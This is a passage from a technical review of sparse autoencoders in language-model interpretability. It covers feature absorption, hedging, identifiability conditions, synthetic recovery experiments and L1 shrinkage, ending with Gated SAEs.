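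Lowering λ doesn't help either in a hierarchy, where the child never appears without the parent. If the child sometimes appears alone, a child latent that leans towards the parent by a small δ wrongly adds a little of the parent's direction on those occasions. That error grows as δ², while the penalty saved on joint appearances grows as δ. For positively correlated features of strength 1, a slight lean therefore lowers the loss, which is lowest when δ is about λ/2 times the ratio of joint appearances to solo ones. With λ = 0.1 and equal numbers of each, δ is about 0.05, and the latent's cosine with the true child direction is still 0.999. (For independent features, a small adjustment to the decoder's constant cancels even this lean.) The lean grows as solo appearances become rarer, and when there are none, no error offsets the saving at any λ above zero.

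Real features presumably vary in strength, which makes absorption partial. Suppose the parent's strength ranges from 5 to 15 when the child is present, and the child's strength is always 10. A child latent pointing along **q** + 0.5**p** can then absorb 5 units of the parent on each of these inputs without any reconstruction error. The parent latent still fires on most of them, but its activation is 5 too low, in addition to ordinary shrinkage. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of absorption in language models doesn't count cases where the parent latent fires weakly, so it would miss this partial absorption.

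### What extra latents do

The same lower bound implies that when a large dictionary has spare latents, the L1 objective has a lower minimum in which some latents represent chance combinations of unrelated features. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four features that fired independently, it recovered all four perfectly, but it had exactly four latents. Features present on 25% and 5% of inputs coincide by chance on 1.25% of them. A ReLU encoder can detect this coincidence, so a fifth latent pointing along the sum of the two features would lower the loss by 0.586λ each time (before shrinkage).

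*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, with an ideal encoder and a wide enough dictionary, the loss is lowest when the dictionary has a separate latent for every ray in the training data, meaning every distinct direction that an activation vector takes. Only one latent then fires on each input.

This counts against Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about the ideal features in an unlimited dictionary, because the dictionary that minimizes the L1 objective in that limit is a set of data points. If SAEs of practical size find the model's features, it is partly because they have too few latents to reach a lower loss some other way. No SAE in use has nearly as many latents as there are distinct directions in billions of activation vectors, but feature splitting is what the first steps towards that limit would look like.

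### When a whole family collapses into one direction

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for what they also call absorption, though it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. In *HiPACE*, the SAE keeps a latent for the parent feature and loses those for its children. For example, apples, bananas and pears are all reconstructed as "fruit", without the differences between them.

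In their model each child's vector is the parent direction plus a residual of length α that belongs to that child alone, with all the residuals at right angles to each other and to the parent. An input contains *k* children at once. They compare two ways to encode it under an L0 cost of λ per active latent:

1. One latent for each active child. The reconstruction is perfect and the sparsity cost is λ*k*.
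2. One latent for the parent, firing at strength *k*. The sparsity cost is λ, but the reconstruction misses every residual, for a squared error of α²*k*.

The second is cheaper once λ exceeds

λ_c = α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

For three children with residuals of length 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. It falls towards α² as more children are active together. There is no threshold for a single child, because both options use one latent and only the first is exact.

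The theorem compares only these two pure strategies. A mixed strategy, with a parent latent and latents for some of the residuals, can achieve a lower loss than either one, but never lower than both at the same λ. The formula also doesn't apply to an L1 penalty, because the L1 penalty on the parent latent grows with *k*, whereas the L0 penalty is the same however strongly the latent fires. In the example above, encoding the parent alone cuts the L0 penalty by two thirds but the L1 penalty by only about 11%, so an L1 autoencoder gains much less from collapsing a family.

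Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on 30 synthetic settings and found the predicted crossover within 15% in all of them. They did this by computing the loss of the same two strategies input by input, so the check confirms little beyond the averaging. When they trained TopK autoencoders, the crossover came within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with 16 children per family, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside residual ones.

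They also looked at public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using word families from the lexical database WordNet. For each family, they measured how much closer the decoder directions lay to the parent than to the children. This measure followed the predicted ordering of families, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families that weren't used to choose the statistic. Random groupings of words showed no such correlation. Pushing the model along a family's parent direction raised the score of the parent category, but pushing it along child directions had effects of similar size, so the test doesn't identify a parent feature that the model uses.

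### When L1 finds the right latents in a known dictionary

L1 does recover the truth under some conditions, and the mildest setting to ask about is one where the dictionary is already correct and only the activations are unknown. The rule from the section on overlapping latents answers it. An inactive latent stays off only if its direction has a dot product of at most λ/2 with the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. When the true latents are active, this requires

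**d**ⱼ · (*D* *G*⁻¹**1**) ≤ 1 for every inactive latent *j*,

where *D* holds the active directions side by side. This is a version of the irrepresentable condition from the lasso literature, for activations that can't be negative. In words, no inactive direction may resemble the active ones too much taken together. The true strengths must also be large enough to survive shrinkage.

Absorption can break the condition. If **p** and **q** are the true active directions and the dictionary also has a latent halfway between them, that latent's dot product with **p** + **q** is 1.41, and it activates in their place.

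A cruder test, incoherence, uses only the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If this is below 1/(2*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of truly active latents, the irrepresentable condition must hold. Among 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.044 or more, so the guarantee covers at most 11 active latents. By comparison, Anthropic's April 2024 autoencoders had between 33 and 70 active latents at the default λ.

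The irrepresentable condition always holds for an input with a single active latent, and it can hold for one with several, so Chaudhry and colleagues overstate the case when they say that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily violate it. For a dictionary of the size above with random directions, I roughly estimate that an input with 10 active latents would almost never violate the condition, while one with 39 would have a few dozen inactive latents that do. Real directions aren't random, and related features probably overlap more than random ones would, which makes violations more common. So even with the true dictionary, an L1 penalty would often turn on some latents whose features are absent.

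### When the true dictionary is the minimum

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. The lower bound on the loss implies that it should succeed when every activation vector contains only one feature. Each input then points along a true direction, so the true dictionary reaches the bound on every input, and any other dictionary that does so must contain the same directions. The encoder must also keep each latent off when a neighbouring feature appears.

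Published recovery theorems make similar assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that features are independent and identically distributed, each absent with the same probability, and counts recovery as full if the minimum matches the true features, ignoring their order and any unused latents. Dorrell describes two existing theorems. One requires extreme sparsity and no positive dot products between feature directions. The other uses an approximation to the loss that is valid only when features are sparse enough.

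Language-model activations are unlikely to satisfy such assumptions. A token's vector has to represent its spelling, meaning, grammar and context at once. Many of these properties imply others, and features in such a hierarchy can't be independent.

Dorrell, by contrast, assumes nothing about how the data arose. He derives conditions that any dictionary and set of activations must satisfy at a local minimum of the L1 loss, given an encoder that finds the best activations for every input. One of these conditions concerns pairs of latents, and for a dictionary of two it works as follows.

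1. Take the second latent's activations on all inputs, subtract their average, and divide by the size of the lowest resulting value. The latent's "off" state becomes −1.
2. Keep only the inputs on which the first latent is off, and note the smallest and largest values that remain.
3. The cosine between the two decoder directions, with its sign reversed, must lie between those two values. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

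Independent, sparse features easily satisfy the condition. When one is off, the other still covers its full range, from −1 to some large number, so the condition allows any cosine between their directions. Features that are never off at the same time violate it if their directions are close. When he trained two-latent dictionaries on small datasets of these kinds, the true features were stable only where the condition held.

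The parent and child fail the condition whatever the angle between their directions. When the parent is off, the child is off too, so the only remaining value is −1. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two directions the same. The true pair therefore can't be even a local minimum, and gradient descent started from the correct answer would move away from it. The absorbed latents meet the condition with a cosine of 0.71, because they never fire together and are often both off, so each covers its full range while the other is off.

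The general requirement is that switching one feature off shouldn't restrict the values the others can take, which Dorrell relates to an older idea called range independence. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also pass at any angle, as long as they are all absent at least half the time. Anything with the form "every X is a Y" fails. Language models probably have many features that meet these requirements and many that don't.

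Dorrell reports that real SAEs satisfy his conditions on the data they were trained on, and increasingly fail them as the test data moves further from it. The result on training data suggests that trained SAEs get close enough to a minimum for the theory to describe them, despite their simple encoders. The failures on other data cast doubt on whether SAEs recover a model's true features. The conditions depend on how often things occur together in a particular corpus, so two corpora could give different dictionaries for the same language model, even though its features haven't changed.

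### Agreement between runs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This is a weaker requirement than matching the true features.

Their impossibility theorem shows that two encoders can share a dictionary and still activate different latents. There is a dictionary such that, for any continuous encoder that activates at most *k* latents and uses all of them some of the time, a second encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on a share of the inputs. For example, the unit vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) add up to (0, 0, 1.6), and so do (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). An SAE that receives this sum has no basis for choosing between the pairs.

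The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs have them. It also concerns encoders that limit the number of active latents, such as the TopK autoencoders used in the paper. An L1 penalty breaks some ties that this limit doesn't, because two sets of latents that reconstruct an input equally well often have different total activations. It doesn't break the tie above, where both pairs have a total activation of 2.

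Nelson and colleagues then add conditions under which the activations are nearly unique. One is an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires the decoded vector to be about as long as the activation vector for any combination of latents drawn from two firing patterns that occur in the data. Latents that the SAE has to distinguish must therefore have nearly perpendicular directions. Anyone can measure this property on a trained SAE, and Nelson and colleagues report that the dictionaries learned in practice satisfy it.

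Another condition, which they call sufficient richness, requires that for any latent, two random inputs have some chance of sharing only that latent. The true features of a hierarchy violate this condition. Any two inputs that share "short" also share its parent, "starts with S", so they never share "short" alone. The condition holds once absorption stops the parent latent from firing on those inputs.

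Both Dorrell's condition and this one therefore exclude the true description of a hierarchy and admit the absorbed one. Two training runs could agree closely because both learned the same wrong latents.

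## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The calculations so far describe the SAE with the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. On synthetic data, researchers can check a trained SAE against the true features. In small experiments, L1 autoencoders recovered independent features perfectly and absorbed hierarchical ones, much as the calculations predict. In a larger experiment, they reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly but found hardly any of the true features.

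### Four orthogonal features

The four-feature experiment by Chanin and colleagues, used earlier to illustrate absorption, also gives the clearest case of recovery. They trained the SAE on 100 million vectors with 50 entries each, with λ = 0.00003. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When feature 1 appeared only alongside feature 0, the latents for features 0 and 1 showed absorption, while those for features 2 and 3 stayed correct.

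The penalty in this experiment was extremely weak. Rescaling the data as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe gives a λ of about 0.0006 (calculated from the firing rates), compared with Anthropic's default of 5. Absorption still appeared, which fits the earlier result that lowering λ doesn't remove it in a strict hierarchy.

The paper calls the penalty simply "L1 loss", and its proof uses the plain sum of activations. If the decoder vectors could also have any length, training could have used the loophole that decoder-norm weighting closes. The activations from a follow-up experiment suggest otherwise. In that experiment, the strength of feature 0 varied from input to input:

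| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Latent for feature 0 | Latent for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Suppose the decoder vectors have length one. To supply one unit of feature 1, a latent firing at 1.27 must also supply 0.78 units of feature 0, because 1² + 0.78² ≈ 1.27². That leaves 0.22 units for the other latent, which is exactly what the table shows. The results therefore look like those of a unit-norm L1 autoencoder, which has the same minima as the April 2024 objective. (The numbers can't rule out code that trained decoder vectors of any length and rescaled them afterwards.)

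The table also shows partial absorption. When both features are present, the activation of the latent for feature 0 is 0.78 too low, and it is zero when the feature's strength is below about 0.78.

A third version of the experiment departs from the theory. Feature 1 appeared with feature 0 on 95% of its occurrences and alone on the other 5%. When both appeared, the latent for feature 1 fired at 1.05 and the latent for feature 0 at 0.67. With unit-length decoder vectors, the latent for feature 1 therefore leaned toward feature 0, supplying about 0.32 units of it for each unit of feature 1. The formula for merely correlated features (λ/2 times the ratio of joint to solo appearances) predicts a lean of about 0.0003 at the λ of the main experiment. The observed lean is about a thousand times larger, so unless this run used a much stronger penalty, training stopped well short of the minimum. Solo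 appearances may have been so rare that the autoencoder first learned the solution for a strict hierarchy and further training was slow to undo it.

Absorption isn't specific to L1 either. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 orthogonal features. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents (L0) but lets the number vary from input to input.

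### Hedging, when there are too few latents

The four-feature SAE had a latent for every feature, but SAEs trained on language models probably have far fewer latents than the model has features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this shortage causes a different distortion, called hedging. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent mixes in some of the other feature's direction.

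The simplest experiments used two orthogonal features of strength 1 and an SAE with a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one. The decoder bias included the other feature at a strength of 0.2, its average over all inputs.

They then made the second feature a child of the first, present a fifth of the time the parent was. The latent now pointed mostly at the parent but partly towards the child. In both the encoder and the decoder, its cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent.

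We can derive this lean from the squared error alone. Suppose there is no penalty and the latent uses the same unit vector as its encoder template and its decoder direction. The inputs are **p** (the parent alone) 20% of the time and **p** + **q** (parent and child) 5% of the time. A latent pointing along **p** misses the child completely, so its average squared error is 0.05. Leaning towards **q** makes the reconstruction of **p** slightly worse but that of **p** + **q** much better. The best direction has a **q** component 0.24 times its **p** component, which lowers the average error to 0.038. This direction is the first principal component of the data, the single direction that captures most of its size.

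A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it leans. When the calculation includes shrinkage, some lean still lowers the loss for any λ below 2. At λ = 2, a latent pointing along the parent wouldn't fire when the parent appears alone.

The penalty can help when features are only positively correlated. Chanin and colleagues let the second feature appear on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. The latent hedged at λ = 0.001 but learned the first feature correctly at λ = 0.1. The penalty discourages a positive component of the second feature because it would make the latent fire on some inputs that contain only that feature. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent takes on a negative component of the second feature. That component doesn't cause extra firing, so raising λ didn't remove it. With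 two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features in both cases.

Hedging and absorption have different causes, so reducing one can worsen the other:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Term of the loss responsible | Sparsity penalty | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One feature has none |
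| Effect on the latent | Encoder and decoder change differently | Encoder and decoder change alike |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Makes it worse | Reduces it |

Because every SAE variant trains on reconstruction error, replacing the L1 penalty doesn't remove the cause of hedging.

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over some of the features mixed into the old ones, and the old decoder vectors should change along the directions of the new ones. The old vectors changed more along these directions than along random ones at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents. It also appeared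 smaller in L1 SAEs than in BatchTopK ones, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages hedging between positively correlated features.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this with BatchTopK autoencoders, because the user can set their L0 directly. They began with five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

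They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training moved away from it, and the latents for features 1 to 4 all took on some of feature 0's direction. An SAE that can't use enough latents has to leave something out of some reconstructions. Since feature 0 often accompanies feature 1, adding a little of feature 0's direction to feature 1's latent recovers part of what is missing. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, their latents took on a negative component of it instead.

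The squared error was also lower with the wrong latents in a larger experiment, which had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, random correlations, and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true features as its encoder and decoder and the same L0 limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected squared error.

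This undermines the common practice of plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the SAE with the lower curve. Below the true L0, an SAE with mixed latents would have a lower curve than one with the correct features.

Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. When L0 changed during training, SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

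Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar effects in JumpReLU autoencoders but didn't train L1 ones. Under an L1 penalty, a high λ lowers L0 by turning off weakly active latents, so training pushes the remaining latents in the same way to compensate for the missing ones. If the result carries over to L1 autoencoders, setting λ too high would mix features as well as shrink their activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

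### 256 features in 64 dimensions

The features in all these experiments were at right angles, so there was no superposition. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 autoencoders on features in superposition and got a very different result. The protocol comes from a research agenda in which Lionel Levine proves that the best dictionary for two nested features merges them. Plascencia ran the experiment to find out when training recovers the true features and when it merges them.

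The data contained 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was present on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, so an input had about eight active features. In some conditions, a share of the features formed nested (parent-child) pairs. The SAEs had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length one, so their loss has the same minima as the April 2024 loss with the same λ and no decoder constant. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.

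Plascencia fixed these definitions in advance and trained 200 SAEs across ten settings. None recovered all 256 features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merge. Only 0.42% of the possible matches between features and latents reached the threshold. The median cosine between a feature and its closest decoder direction was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Random directions would give about 0.34 (a rough calculation for 256 latents), so training moved the decoder towards the features, but not close to most of them.

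Reconstruction was still almost perfect, because the SAEs activated a share of their latents 10 to 28 times as large as the share of true features present. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

In the setting with the highest median cosine, doubling the training raised that cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, so the lack of full recoveries wasn't a result of stopping too early. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with ordinary minibatches, covering all 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, and again found no full recoveries and no merges. The best combination recovered 4.6% of the features on average. The share of nested pairs made little difference, but nesting a feature also made it rarer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

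### Was the penalty strong enough?

Plascencia's penalty was weak compared with the strength of the features. The largest coefficient was 0.01, which corresponds to λ = 0.02 in the notation used here because Plascencia's loss halves the squared error. Shrinkage would reduce an isolated latent's activation by only 0.01, on features with strengths of 1 to 2.

We can also convert the largest penalty coefficient to the April 2024 scale. Without nesting, Plascencia's vectors have an average length of about 4.2, while Anthropic's preprocessing would give vectors with 64 entries an average length of 8. The converted coefficient is λ ≈ 0.04, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's default of 5. The default would be too strong for this data, since it would keep an isolated latent at zero whenever its feature's strength was below about 1.3. A fair test would use a coefficient between these two values.

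The number of active latents also suggests that the penalty was too weak. In the 256-latent SAEs, between 75 and 123 latents were active on a typical input, more than the vector's 64 dimensions. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct any vector even if none of its latents match the features. For example, it could have two latents pointing in opposite directions along each of 64 perpendicular axes and activate one from each pair.

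A rough calculation suggests that the loss favoured a solution of this kind:

1. With opposite pairs, reconstruction is perfect and the activations sum to about 27 on a typical input. At λ = 0.02, the loss is about 0.54.
2. With the true dictionary and the right eight latents active, the activations sum to about 12, for a penalty of only 0.24.
3. But the features overlap, so an encoder that computes one dot product per latent misjudges each strength by about 0.5. Across eight latents, this adds about 2 to the squared error.

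The true dictionary would have the lower loss only if λ were about seven times the strongest penalty Plascencia tested. The diffuse phase may therefore be close to the minimum of this loss, rather than a failure to reach it. Plascencia leaves this open, noting that Levine's proof assumes ideal activations instead of a single-pass encoder.

Raising the penalty did not always help. With half the pairs nested, the median cosine rose with λ to 0.727 at the second-strongest penalty, then fell to 0.584 at the strongest. Plascencia suggests that shrinkage may be the cause, though an isolated latent seems to shrink too little to explain such a drop. It isn't clear whether the cosine would recover at still stronger penalties.

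### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem of a weak penalty by fixing L0 at the correct value, but it doesn't test an L1 autoencoder on synthetic data. The synthetic features had random directions and fired independently, with an average of 20 active per input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for each feature.

The near-total failure of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, mentioned earlier, occurred in the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common. (Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents, and each set has to reconstruct the input by itself.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

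TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, even with 32 features per dimension. A correct average L0 alone doesn't explain this success, because BatchTopK had one too. TopK also had the wrong number of features on most inputs, because the true number varied and, by calculation, was exactly 20 on only about 9% of them. The study suggests that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer other solutions for training to find, but it doesn't test this explanation.

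In a more realistic setting, some features appeared on about 6% of inputs and others on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the common ones. A rare feature contributes little to the average squared error, so giving it a latent reduces that error only slightly. The L1 loss is also an average over inputs, so it should have the same bias toward common features.

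### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine these difficulties at a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active on each input. A hierarchy of 128 trees contains 10,880 of the features, and siblings in a tree are never active together. There are also random correlations between features, and common features appear hundreds of times as often as rare ones.

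The benchmark has 16,384 features, but its standard SAE has only 4,096 latents, so the SAE can't recover them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. Their scores therefore measure how well the SAE's latents match their corresponding features, rather than how many features the SAE finds.

This experiment tests the April 2024 approach most directly of those in this section. The L1 autoencoders follow Anthropic's April procedure, except that λ rises over the first third of training instead of the first 5%. A controller then adjusts λ until the SAE reaches a target L0 between 15 and 45, which avoids the dense activations in Plascencia's experiment. Dead latents weren't a problem for the L1 autoencoders.

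None of the SAE architectures recovered the known features cleanly. Matryoshka SAEs were the best at matching feature directions and at detecting when features were present, with a detection F1 score of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally well, ranking between the best and worst architectures. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 score of 0.974, so the activation vectors contained enough information to detect those features far more accurately than the SAE latents did.

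The L1 autoencoder had a lower F1 score than Matryoshka at every L0 tested. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the hierarchy deeper, the L1 autoencoder did poorly on every metric. It did better when feature strengths varied widely, matching feature directions more closely than any other architecture, though detection became worse for all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have no explanation for the closer match.

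Matching Pursuit SAEs give the clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery. They select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before selecting the next. They reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on directions and detection. When the same features were packed into fewer dimensions, their reconstruction improved while their recovery got worse. Their more flexible encoder seems to use accidental overlaps between features to fit the input. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' decision to use a simple encoder, though for a different reason.

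*Sanity Checks* also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench. Recovery here is the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
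| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here, although it matched directions best in the benchmark's own tests. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so neither ranking is reliable on its own. The true L0 was 34, and every design recovered features better at an L0 of 100 than at 20. This fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

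### Why small experiments succeed and larger ones fail

The small experiments differ from the larger ones in several ways at once, including the interference caused by superposition, which we can quantify. If a latent uses its feature's direction as its template, its typical response to unrelated features is roughly the length of the input vector divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The last column compares this interference with a typical feature strength.

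| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active per input | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature experiment | 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 50-feature experiment on L0 | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0% |
| Plascencia, without nesting | 256 | 64 | 8 | about 35% |
| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | about 50% |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | about 20% |

When features don't interfere, a single dot product measures a feature's strength exactly. The true dictionary then reconstructs the input without error, and a very weak penalty is enough to give it a lower loss than a denser solution. Interference adds a reconstruction error that a denser solution can avoid, so the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the difference in error. This would explain why λ = 0.00003 was enough for four orthogonal features, while λ = 0.02 failed for 256 overlapping ones.

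TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the data with the most interference, so recovery is possible despite interference. Its recovery fell to 43% when the features differed in frequency, so rarity is a separate obstacle. SynthSAEBench has less interference, but the SAE has only a quarter as many latents as features, and many features are hierarchical or correlated. Hedging and absorption should both occur there even if training works perfectly.

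None of these experiments isolates the effect of the L1 penalty under superposition. Plascencia's penalties left far too many latents active, *Sanity Checks* trained no L1 autoencoder on its synthetic data, and SynthSAEBench combines superposition with a narrow dictionary and a feature hierarchy. One could test whether the penalty can recover independent features that overlap by training an L1 autoencoder on Plascencia's data without nesting and raising λ until about eight latents are active.

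## Shrinkage measured in language models and the methods that remove it

Shrinkage can be measured in language models even when the true features are unknown, because it makes the reconstructions too short. Studies consistently find that L1 autoencoders shrink their activations and that several newer designs mostly don't. It is harder to tell whether correcting the activation sizes would be enough, or whether the L1 penalty also leads an SAE to learn the wrong latents.

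### Fine-tuning without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey made the first systematic measurement of shrinkage in February 2024. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, credits the pair with drawing attention to the problem.

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The SAEs had an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length one, so their loss has the same minima as the April 2024 objective. Their penalty corresponds to λ ≈ 1, which should lower an isolated latent's activation by about 0.5. The reconstructions averaged 84–89% of the length of the original vectors in the first five layers and 99.5% in the sixth.

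To see how much of this they could repair, they gave each latent a multiplier between the encoder and the decoder, then trained parts of each SAE further without the L1 penalty. The table below reports perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Inserting an SAE's reconstructions into the model raises perplexity, and the last column gives the share of that increase that fine-tuning removed.

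| Parts trained further | Reduction in squared error | Perplexity rise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder constant | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, decoder constant and decoder vectors | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Training the original SAEs for as long with the penalty still on gave gains of only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the larger gains came from removing the penalty. Multipliers alone gave about two thirds of the benefit without changing the directions or when the latents fire. Wright and Sharkey also tried training the encoder or its biases, but many more latents then fired on each input because there was no longer a penalty to keep them off.

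The theory predicts that every isolated latent shrinks by the same amount, so weak latents should need the largest multipliers to correct them. Wright and Sharkey found this pattern in layer 5, where the correlation between a latent's multiplier and the logarithm of its average activation was −0.71. When they measured the correction as an amount added instead of a factor, the correlation almost vanished (−0.08), also as predicted.

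But latents that fired more often also needed larger corrections, which the theory for isolated latents doesn't predict. The correlation with firing frequency was 0.79 for the multiplier and 0.57 for the amount added. One possible reason is an effect that Wright and Sharkey call regression dilution. When a latent fires rarely, more of its firing is likely to be accidental interference from other features. The best multiplier for such a latent is smaller, because a larger one would also amplify this noise.

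Fine-tuning the decoder can't remove that noise, which comes from the encoder, or restore the weak appearances on which the latent didn't fire. In the first five layers, the average length of the reconstructions rose from 87% of the original to 94%.

### Separating shrinkage from missing pieces

Some or all of the remaining 6% could come from features that have no latent, rather than from shrinkage. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the SAE has a latent for the first direction but none for the second. Even if that latent fires at exactly the right strength, the reconstruction is (3, 0), which is only 60% as long as the input.

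Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that separates the two, called the relative reconstruction bias. It is the number γ by which we should divide all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs:

γ = (average of ‖**x̂**‖²) / (average of **x̂** · **x**)

In the example above, γ is 9/9 = 1, so there is no shrinkage. In the toy case from the start, where the SAE reconstructed (3, 1) as (2.5, 0.5), γ is 6.5/8, or about 0.81.

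If an SAE has γ = 1 but reconstructs imperfectly, its reconstructions must still be too short, because their average squared length equals that of the inputs minus the average squared error. The researchers designed γ to exclude this unavoidable shortening, as they explained after Sam Marks found a mistake in their first derivation. The correction made little difference to values near 1.

L1 autoencoders had γ below 1 on both GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and Pythia-2.8B, and the bias got worse as λ increased. Gated SAEs had γ close to 1. Chaudhry and colleagues report that L1 autoencoders on Pythia-70M with about 22 active latents lost up to roughly 25% of their magnitude.

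Because γ is a single average, it is a poor measure of shrinkage in weak features. In the earlier example, λ = 5 reduces strengths of 10, 3 and 2 to 7.5, 0.5 and 0. If each feature is present alone on a third of the inputs, γ is 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 for the strongest feature alone, even though the other two have lost 83% and 100% of their strength.

A γ of 1 isn't evidence that the latents are right. If the squared error is the only part of the loss that depends on the sizes of the latents' contributions, training can scale all the reconstructions by whatever factor fits best, so γ is 1 at the minimum for any set of latents, including wrong ones.

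### How other designs avoid the bias

The L1 penalty both keeps most latents off and reduces the activations of those that fire. Only the first effect is useful. Gated SAEs therefore compute the decision to fire separately from the size of the activation:

1. A gate takes the dot product of the input with the latent's template and adds a bias. The latent may fire only if the result is positive.
2. A second calculation gives the size. It uses the same template, multiplied by a learned factor, and a bias of its own.
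3. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's value before the yes-or-no decision. The decision itself passes no gradient back, so a further loss term trains the gate by requiring its values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder.

Suppose an isolated feature has strength *s*. The gate's value shrinks to *s* − λ/2, as an ordinary L1 activation does, but the decoder in the main reconstruction receives the second calculation's result instead. Only the squared error trains that result, so nothing pushes it below *s*.

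Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for a comparable reconstruction, even though the L1 autoencoders were given 50% more latents to equalise training compute.

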